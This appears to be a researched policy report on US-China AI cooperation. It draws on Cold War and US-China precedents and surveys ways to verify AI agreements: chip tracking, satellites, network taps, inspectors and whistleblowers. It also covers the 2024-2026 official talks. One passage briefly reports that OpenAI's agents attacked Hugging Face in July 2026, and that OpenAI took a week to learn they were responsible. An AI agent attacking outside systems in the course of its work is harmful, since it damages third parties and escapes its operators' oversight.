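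In May 1972, the same month as the naval agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit their missiles and missile defences. Each side used its own satellites to count the other's launchers. This shows that governments that deeply distrust each other can still agree to limits, at least when each can check for itself whether the other is keeping them.

### The nuclear laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report

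American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists first met through exchanges in basic physics in the 1970s. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos until 1997, wanted to turn these contacts into a programme like the one he had begun with Russian laboratories. He thought the safety of China's weapons was a problem worth working on. In 1994 he and his colleagues concluded that China had built its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. If a weapon's conventional explosive went off by accident, the design apparently did not guarantee that there would be no significant nuclear explosion.

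The State Department approved exchanges in July 1994, and that October Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, where China's weapons laboratory is based. Their hosts were candid and wanted to cooperate on weapons safety, among other subjects, but they were less candid about their own plans. That same week, without Hecker's knowledge, the Chinese laboratory exploded a nuclear device at its test site in the far west. Good conversations between experts evidently reveal only part of what their governments are doing.

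Most officials in Washington worried about espionage and about possible Chinese help to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. They confined the exchanges to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear materials, and officials from six departments and agencies supervised them. Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to guard and account for nuclear materials. But the tighter rules had cut off most of the Americans' contact with the scientists who designed China's weapons, so the weapons safety work that Hecker's hosts had asked for did not happen.

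The programme ended because of separate accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China possessed details of the W-88, an advanced American warhead. A congressional committee under Christopher Cox, set up in 1998 to investigate satellite launches, took up the matter that October. Its classified report of January 1999 concluded that China had stolen designs for the most advanced American warheads. In March, after The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, the laboratory dismissed a scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but he spent months in solitary confinement and eventually pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information.

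Scholars at Stanford University found factual errors in the Cox Report and called several of its conclusions unwarranted, but they did not disprove that China had stolen secrets. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained secret warhead information by spying, which had probably sped up parts of its programme. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also said that contacts between the laboratories could help with safety and with preventing the spread of weapons, and asked for a separate assessment of their value. Hecker has an obvious interest in defending his laboratory, but the panel had no such interest and still saw a case for the contacts.

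Congress and federal agencies nonetheless discouraged them, and Beijing broke off all relations with the American laboratories. When the George W. Bush administration tried to restart the programme in late 2003, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, gave up after several attempts because his colleagues would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial".

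The general's demand was partly about honour. Chinese media had widely reported the Cox accusations, and many people in China believed them. The pioneers of China's bomb found that even their friends and relatives thought they had copied it. American accusations of distillation could offend Chinese AI researchers in the same way, because they also imply that Chinese success is copied.

Work on civilian nuclear security did recover. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved the protection of radioactive materials at 11 facilities. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes joint technical projects that Stanford ran from 2014 to 2020 on subjects such as nuclear terrorism. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China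 Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress) called such work a success and argued that others should learn from it. That judgement now looks too hopeful, at least for governments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, says strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, but they had no authority to commit their governments.

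### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

By 2015 the Obama administration was accusing China of a huge campaign to steal American companies' secrets, which Beijing denied. On 25 September that year, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies. Obama, standing next to Xi, asked, "Are words followed by action?", according to the Los Angeles Times (2015).

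The two governments also promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with malicious activity online. Senior officials were to meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had answered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. The agreement created an early incident channel, and the meetings gave each side a place to complain about unanswered requests. Neither side gained a right to inspect the other's computers, so Washington had to judge compliance from what it and private security companies could see.

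The best public evidence comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company, reviewed 72 hacking groups that it believed worked in China or for Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that more than 70 were under way in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that FireEye told reporters break-ins had fallen by 90% in two years, and that American security executives and government advisers concluded that Beijing seemed to be keeping its word.

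However, the agreement cannot explain most of this fall, because the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye offered several other explanations. Since 2013 security companies had published detailed accounts of Chinese military hacking, and in May 2014 the Justice Department had charged five Chinese officers with hacking. Xi was also bringing military hackers under central control, while his campaign against corruption made it riskier for them to use state equipment for private gain. Shortly before Xi's visit, American officials had signalled that they were preparing sanctions. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told reporters that all of this had contributed to the fall.

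If sanctions and indictments changed Beijing's behaviour, an AI agreement would also need to be backed by a threat. If Xi was reorganising his hackers anyway, the agreement required little of him, and is weak evidence of whether he would keep an AI agreement that went against his interests. The timing fits the indictments and the reorganisation about equally well, since both were under way in 2014.

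The count for the last months in the data may be too low because companies often discover a break-in months after it happens, as the blog emptywheel pointed out. The hackers may also have become better at hiding. FireEye called the remaining threat smaller but more focused, and found that 13 groups had still broken into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after September 2015. Some had collected files on navigation technology, which could be useful to an army or a manufacturer, so it was hard to tell whether they had broken the agreement.

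Commercial bias probably does not explain the fall in Chinese hacking that FireEye reported, because the company made money by responding to attacks and stood to gain from a growing threat. In 2016 it cut jobs and lowered its revenue forecast by more than $50 million as demand weakened, according to International Business Times UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

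American officials never certified that China was complying. In June 2016 one told reporters that the government was still assessing compliance, according to NDTV. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing data from dozens of companies on behalf of China's civilian intelligence service, and called this a breach of China's commitment. Beijing denied the charges. By then the Trump administration was fighting a trade war that it had justified partly by citing Chinese hacking, so it had a motive to stress violations. Even so, the indictment was specific, and commercial theft had probably either resumed or never fully stopped.

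### Military channels between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese armed forces have held talks on safety at sea and in the air since 1998. A Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft still collided near Hainan in April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and the American ambassador had trouble reaching anyone in authority. In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone line.

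In August 2022 Beijing suspended military communication channels with the United States to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House. It also stopped talks on climate change and illegal drugs, which had nothing to do with Taiwan. The following February, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries had a telephone line, but China would not use it when a misunderstanding was quite possible.

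Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts, but these remained limited, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*. Officials also held talks on nuclear arms control that month. Beijing halted those talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but four months later the two presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

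Contacts have grown under Trump. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry said that the two governments would speed up work on a memorandum about crisis communication. American statements after the summit did not mention the memorandum. On 2 and 3 November, defence officials met in Washington and discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information quickly. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

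Press reports of the Pentagon's account called this the first meeting of a crisis communication working group, but Global Times called it the fourth. Beijing's count fits the record better, because a group with nearly the same name met in October 2020, according to South China Morning Post's *China-US tension*. Six years later, the two sides are still discussing how to communicate in a crisis. If the 2020 meeting was the group's first, it has met four times in that period.

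### Why some arrangements lasted

| Arrangement | Promise | How each side could check | What happened in a crisis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas for nuclear locks, 1962 | None | It could not | Nothing to suspend | Some influence on Soviet controls, of unknown size |
| Hotline, 1963 | To keep a line open | Hourly test messages | Leaders used it | Quick explanations, and some threats |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | To avoid dangerous manoeuvres | Crews saw breaches | Annual meetings continued | Fewer dangerous encounters |
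| Laboratory exchanges, 1994 | To work together on agreed subjects | Officials vetted contacts | Both sides withdrew in 1999 | Better protection of civilian nuclear materials |
| Cyber agreement, 2015 | To stop commercial theft | Intelligence and private companies | American officials alleged breaches by 2018 | Fewer visible break-ins for a time, with several causes |
| US-China military channels, since 1998 | To consult and follow rules for encounters | Crews see breaches, but nobody can compel an answer | Beijing suspended talks in 2022 | Some contact, often missing when tension is high |

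The agreements that lasted gave each side little reason to cheat. A captain who aims his guns at a foreign ship gains little and can expect the same in return. The 2015 cyber agreement was closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that receives stolen designs may profit from them for years. Washington therefore had to keep threatening punishment to make restraint worthwhile. Warnings about AI incidents resemble the hotline, since neither side has much to gain by cheating, while limits on AI development resemble the cyber agreement, with more at stake.

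Specialists ran the Incidents at Sea meetings, and their shared experience probably helped. But the laboratory scientists also got on well and could not save their programme. The naval officers exchanged complaints about dangerous manoeuvres, not technology, so no congressman could accuse them of giving secrets away. Cooperation on AI testing would be open to that accusation. The two governments could reduce the risk by recording from the start what each side shared and learned. Such a record would also have made it easier for Brooks to sign his letter.

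### Whether Beijing treats channels as a reward

American officials often complain that Beijing sees communication as a benefit it grants when relations are good, while they see it as insurance for when relations are bad. The events of 2022 and 2024 support this complaint, and Chinese descriptions of the talks are consistent with it. When representatives of the two navies met in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese military said the meeting was guided by the "important consensus" on a constructive relationship, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026). Talks that depend on the leaders' goodwill are likely to suffer when relations worsen.

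Beijing also has a strategic reason for holding back. In the same statement, the Chinese military objected to American "close-in reconnaissance" near China. Rules that make encounters safer also make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate there, which Beijing would rather prevent. This was less of a problem for Moscow, because by 1972 its own navy was following American ships around the world. Chinese officials may hesitate over an AI incident channel for a similar reason if they come to think it makes it easier for American companies to take risks with powerful AI agents.

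Washington has also broken off contacts to punish China. It suspended military exchanges after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and Congress helped end the laboratory exchanges ten years later. Beijing does not break off contacts over every grievance. Global Times reported that the two militaries held three days of maritime talks in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen summit, even though Washington had tightened its chip rules that Monday.

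Disputes over Taiwan seem much more likely than disputes over technology to make Beijing suspend talks. Its main suspensions since 2022 followed a visit to the island and arms sales to it, while years of chip controls have not had the same effect. An AI incident channel might therefore survive the trade war but close during a crisis over Taiwan, when each side would most want to know whether a cyberattack was deliberate. The governments could lower that risk by agreeing in advance that technical staff will keep exchanging messages when political talks stop. Nothing could force Beijing to honour this agreement, but closing the channel would require it to break a specific promise rather than just postpone a meeting.

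### How far these cases apply to AI

Six cases are too few to establish why some agreements lasted and others did not. The Soviet arrangements mostly lasted and the Chinese ones mostly lapsed or faltered, so the partner may have mattered more than the design of the agreement. The Soviet Union was also closer to being America's equal. The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45. China therefore had more to learn from nuclear cooperation than the Soviet Union did, and Americans had more reason to fear giving something away. In AI, the gap between the United States and China is a matter of months, so China's position seems closer to the Soviet Union's in 1972 than to its own in 1994.

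The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement are also famous because they worked. Historians write less about proposals that negotiators abandoned, so a list of well-known agreements makes cooperation between rivals look easier than it is. Including some failures in the list only partly corrects this. An arrangement that nobody used in a crisis can also look successful because it was never tested.

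The greatest difference is that governments owned the warships and the missiles, while private companies build and run most frontier AI. The 2015 agreement comes closest to this situation, because Beijing made a promise about hackers who, in FireEye's view, included contractors and criminals as well as soldiers. It was often impossible to tell how far the state directed them. Johnson could explain the flight towards the *Liberty* within hours because American commanders had ordered it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI did not know for a week that they were responsible. Until then, an American president could not have used a hotline to explain the attack.

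## Whether promises about AI can be checked

In 1972 American satellites could count Soviet missile silos because a silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose. A data centre is just as easy to photograph, but from above it looks the same whether it is training a frontier model or recommending videos. Anyone checking an agreement on AI has to find out both where the chips are and what they are computing.

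*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Each side first declares its data centres and what it uses them for. Inspectors then have to confirm that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared ones. A government that meant to cheat would do so where it was least likely to be caught, so a scheme is only about as good as its weakest check.

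### Which forms of cooperation need verification

The forms of cooperation that need the most trust also need the most verification, and limits on AI development need more than any other form. Governments can exchange views without verification, and they need little of it for incident warnings. A government that receives a testing method can try it out, but the sender cannot see what else the receiver does with it.

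Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rated how well states could verify several kinds of agreement.

| Agreement | With 2025 technology | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | The same |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | The same |
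| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The last column is a forecast that depends on political will neither government has shown. The pledge Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen about human involvement in military decisions belongs in the bottom row. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

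Good verification could replace much of the trust that a limit requires. In the earlier calculation, a government needed to be 67% sure that the other side would keep a limit. Suppose inspectors would catch a breach 90% of the time, early enough for the cheated government to resume its own work and end up no worse off than in an ordinary race. The government would then need to be only 17% sure, the same as for incident warnings. With a 50% chance of detection, it would need to be 50% sure. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that a pact could rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But each government would have to trust the inspectors and their equipment to believe the detection rate.

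### Declarations of data centres

A declaration gives inspectors a list to compare with what they find, though it detects nothing by itself. Governments could exchange lists of data centres now. The lists would reveal where a country's computing power is, and an enemy could use that to choose targets. But Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Declaring what the chips in those centres are used for is more sensitive, because it involves a company's model parameters, data and code.

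The obvious way to cheat is to leave a site off the list. Sales records offer some protection. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace most of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

New chips are easier to follow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company makes the machines needed to print them, and three companies make the fast memory they use. Inspectors could therefore track each chip from the factory to a data centre. However, American export controls work for the same reason, and Beijing would recognise that the inspections depended on the same companies. Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme would also halt production at any factory that inspectors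 could not track, so China would have to open to inspection the chip industry it has been building to escape American control.

### Observation from outside

Satellites can look for undeclared data centres without anyone's permission, and they reveal little that foreign intelligence agencies could not already see. The best clue is the cooling equipment. A data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment normally found only on much larger buildings. Smaller data centres are harder to spot, because one with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

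Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one open test, in which a computer program examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They admit that intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody was trying to hide the buildings in that test. They think a deliberately concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips is possible, though difficult at the upper end.

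Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres because data centres draw power steadily, while most commercial buildings do not. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw power steadily, so inspectors would need to visit the suspicious sites. They would also need records from the other country's power companies, and a data centre with its own generators might not appear in those records.

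### How visible a training run is

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take one chip 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 69 million hours, if the chip delivered 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. On 100,000 such chips, it would take 29 days. The table gives the time for this run and for one a hundred times smaller, with Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of power use and visibility.

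| Chips | Power | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Visible to satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours | Yes, and difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 3 days | Usually, unless someone conceals it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 29 days | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 289 days | No |

A company that wanted to finish the large run at one site within a few months would need a cluster big enough that satellites could probably find it. It could instead divide the work among ten or more smaller sites. Harack and colleagues assume, to be on the safe side, that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency.

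Distillation, which copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, is harder to detect. If this took 10²⁴ operations (an illustrative figure), 1,000 chips could do it in a month in an ordinary-looking building. The original model's owner would be more likely to notice the questions used to collect those answers than an inspector would be to notice the chips.

Better algorithms will also make large runs unnecessary for some purposes. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would then take about 10²⁵ in two years, and 10,000 chips could train it in about a month. A fixed limit on computing would therefore allow increasingly capable models.

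Lowering the limit would solve that problem but make cheating harder to detect. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agreement led by the United States and China to restrict large training runs and dangerous research. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s. Satellites can't spot groups that small, so the scheme would depend on tracking chips.

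In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled a pause in frontier development and found that cheating also becomes faster as chips accumulate, which leaves each side less time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Eventually the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. In his calibrated example, verified safety research by both sides keeps the agreement going until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring keeps it going until month 31.8, though the exact months depend on his assumptions. He also found that if the side that is ahead pauses, it keeps its lead for longer than the size of the lead suggests, because the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes.

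### Records from chips and networks

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to know what the chips computed. Some AI chips already have security features that could help. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of the code and data used to train each model. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program both have examined, and each sees only the result. An American tester could learn whether a Chinese model had passed a safety test without seeing the model's parameters, and the Chinese developer would not see the test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with Anthropic.

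These features were designed for ordinary customers, and a hostile government could probably break them. Baker and colleagues mention that a graduate student used a laptop to defeat a certified Intel security module in 2020. Engineers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, according to Harack and colleagues, so a buyer cannot rule out a hidden function.

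Separate devices avoid some of these problems. A network tap can record samples of the data that chips exchange, and a power sensor can show whether the chips used more power than the declared job required. Inspectors could also rerun random parts of a declared training run to see if they get nearly the same result. To keep the data secret, the tap can store a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the data that does not reveal it. If the developer later produces the data for a test, inspectors can use the string to confirm that it is the same data. Harack and colleagues propose running these tests in a neutral data centre that both countries would help to build and guard.

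A cheat could tamper with the taps, or hide a forbidden run by faking the records of one that never took place. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install separate devices within months, although they say making the network scheme work on a large scale needs more research. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around both the chip features and the separate devices until research progresses substantially.

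Since then, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has proposed a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster, even if there is no processor that both sides trust. It does not address undeclared clusters. In late November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that included Chinese and American scholars, reviewed the options in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They found that the methods still varied in maturity and called for more research and testing, so a treaty signed now could not rely on these cluster records.

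### Inspectors

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for this technology. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. They could notice banned research that used too few chips to register on a power meter.

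Inspectors would also see almost everything else at a company. They couldn't memorise a model's parameters, but an inspector who understood a new training method could remember it and take that knowledge home. American companies that accuse Chinese ones of distillation would be very reluctant to let Chinese inspectors read their messages. Escorts, which nuclear inspectors have long accepted, would reduce the risk of spying, but they would also make it easier to steer inspectors away from things a company wanted to hide. A company could move a forbidden project to another building or a military contractor, so inspectors would still depend on someone finding every site.

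Governments could instead inspect their own companies and let the other side check the inspectors' work. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues studied inspections under past arms-control treaties in *Who Watches?* and recommended that near-term agreements begin with bilateral government oversight of laboratories. Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) drew on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and suggested a three-layer system for a larger treaty, but did not address whether the United States and China would accept one.

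Neither country has the domestic inspectors such a system would need. Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind a public chatbot, but no outside evaluator has a continuing role inside a laboratory, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How the two superpowers would tame AI") reports that many of the most skilled Chinese experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to companies' best models. It also reports that the American government's testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, about a sixth of its British counterpart's.

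### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee can reveal a hidden data centre, a false record or a forbidden project without new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the methods closest to being ready. They would restrict these programmes to private reports about breaches of the agreement, so employees would not have to expose trade secrets in public.

The more people know about a project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 87% with 200 people, but only 18% with 20. The real chances would be lower because a government planning to cheat would choose loyal staff and watch them.

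Employees also need somewhere safe to report cheating. A Chinese engineer who told Americans about a secret training run could face prosecution for spying, and so could an American who told Beijing. An agreement could allow them to report to a joint body and forbid retaliation, but the government they had exposed would still control the police. Whistleblowers are therefore a useful additional check, especially on companies that cheat without their government's knowledge, but a weak defence against a government that organises the cheating.

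### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chips

Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip, for China to comply with American export controls. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors, hidden features that would give an outsider access to a chip or control over it. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

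Lawmakers had in fact called for exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. In May Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require this, and House members had introduced a similar bill. Eight days before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks to keep chips out of countries of concern.

A location check can work by timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem more distant but cannot make it seem closer. To cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in a device near the server. The check gives a chip's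 rough location but does not show what the chip is computing, so it would not catch a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors through which anyone could access or control them. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips also had no kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a hidden control would help hackers, and recalled the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that Washington promoted in the 1990s and later abandoned. He was addressing American lawmakers as well as Beijing. In December Nvidia said it was developing optional monitoring software for customers, which could help show where their chips were.

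The summons is weak evidence of what Chinese officials feared, because they also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and casting doubt on the H20 helped with that. But it is reasonable to fear a foreign control hidden in a chip, and some verification proposals would add such controls openly. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include kill switches and three include export controls on AI chips. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that block forbidden work, which could let whoever approves the work shut down a rival's data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that others could use verification tools for harmful purposes.

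American advocates sometimes recommend both verification and a larger American lead over China. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the US government speed up work on verification so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements. It also recommends extending the American lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A Chinese official who read both recommendations might conclude that the verification equipment was part of the leverage. American officials would probably be just as suspicious of a Chinese-made network tap in an American data centre.

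### Equipment that both sides can inspect

Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same monitoring devices, with simple, published designs that experts from each side have examined and perhaps developed together. Each country could supervise the manufacture of its devices, scan them on arrival and take some apart. Inspectors who dismantle 100 of 1,000 devices at random have a better than 99% chance of picking at least one altered device if 50 have been altered, but about a 65% chance if only ten have. They would then still have to recognise the alteration.

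The devices should record data without being able to switch anything off. Keeping them disconnected from the internet would make it harder for them to leak secrets or receive hidden commands. If an agreement needed a way to stop chips remotely, requiring several parties to approve each use would prevent one government from using it alone.

Harack and colleagues note that network taps do not need the most advanced chips. Factories with older technology could make them under joint supervision, so Washington would not have to share the technology that its export controls protect. They also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could visit without seeing anything else of value.

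Some Chinese experts are interested in this kind of verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University centre, Dong argues that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing development.

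Verification equipment that both sides accept would remove one reason to refuse a limit, but the two countries would still be competing for the lead. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports no clear consensus on how much even fully tested tools would change governments' decisions.

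## What the official talks of 2024 to 2026 have produced

So far the two governments have agreed on almost nothing that inspectors would need to check. Their official talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024, lapsed for two years, and resumed in 2026 as part of their trade negotiations.

### Geneva, May 2024

At a summit in California in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that government experts from both countries should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials, according to The White House (2024). Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation. The Chinese readout, as translated by Geopolitechs, lists officials from the science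 and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the cyberspace regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their AI industry. Geopolitechs reported that some on the American side complained privately that Beijing had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials who did not seriously discuss the most advanced models. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also argue that mismatched delegations let the discussion drift into politics and trade.

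That explanation is only partly convincing. Several of the Chinese bodies that took part regulate or promote technology, and the two Americans in charge were policy officials themselves. Beijing may have sent people who knew little about frontier models, but engineers would also have protested against chip controls if instructed to.

Each government published its own readout. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* reported that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, while in its readout the United States referred to keeping lines of communication open to manage competition. The talks produced no joint statement, shared project or set of rules, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted.

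### The nuclear statement and the lapse

In November 2024 Biden and Xi declared that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, attributes this declaration to the Geneva meeting. The meeting may have helped, but the two governments had already held separate talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, so it is unclear how much the Geneva meeting contributed.

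The statement was also a limited bargain because, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought it sensible to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and they negotiated only when and where to say so. A government could sign such a statement without trusting the other, because it would want to follow the policy even if the other did not.

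That same month, an American-led network of government AI safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco without inviting China. Trump returned to office two months later and showed little interest in reviving the dialogue. The Geneva talks lapsed without either government walking out or announcing their end, and the two did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. In the meantime, American and Chinese officials went on arguing about chips, and academics and former officials kept meeting unofficially.

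### Beijing, May 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model helped revive official interest in the spring of 2026, but Beijing was cautious in public. On 7 May, a week before Trump arrived for a summit with Xi, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry who would lead the Chinese side in AI talks, and the ministry said it had no information.

On 19 May, after Trump had gone home, the Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). It did not say who would attend, when they would meet or what they would discuss. Washington had not issued a similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors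 such as terrorists, but the Chinese announcement did not mention one.

American experts disagreed about what the dialogue should try to achieve. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser degree, America's. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, hoped for a crisis mechanism with red lines on cyber operations, biological weapons, military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both aims too ambitious. They wanted technical specialists to meet regularly and explain what each country was doing about a few specific risks. Neither side would make its safety measures conditional on the other's. They thought red lines could come later, once the meetings had built some trust.

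Four months passed before the two sides met. In that time, the US government barred foreigners from accessing two Anthropic models, lifted the ban on the less capable one, and accused Chinese companies of distillation.

### The first session, September 2026

Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent held the first session during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported that on 20 September they discussed how to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. They also proposed a regular dialogue.

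AI was a small part of the agenda. In its account of 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry reported progress on tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. It said in one sentence that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The account from the state broadcaster CCTV News names He and Bessent as the participants and mentions no technical experts. The ministry later added that the two sides had exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI.

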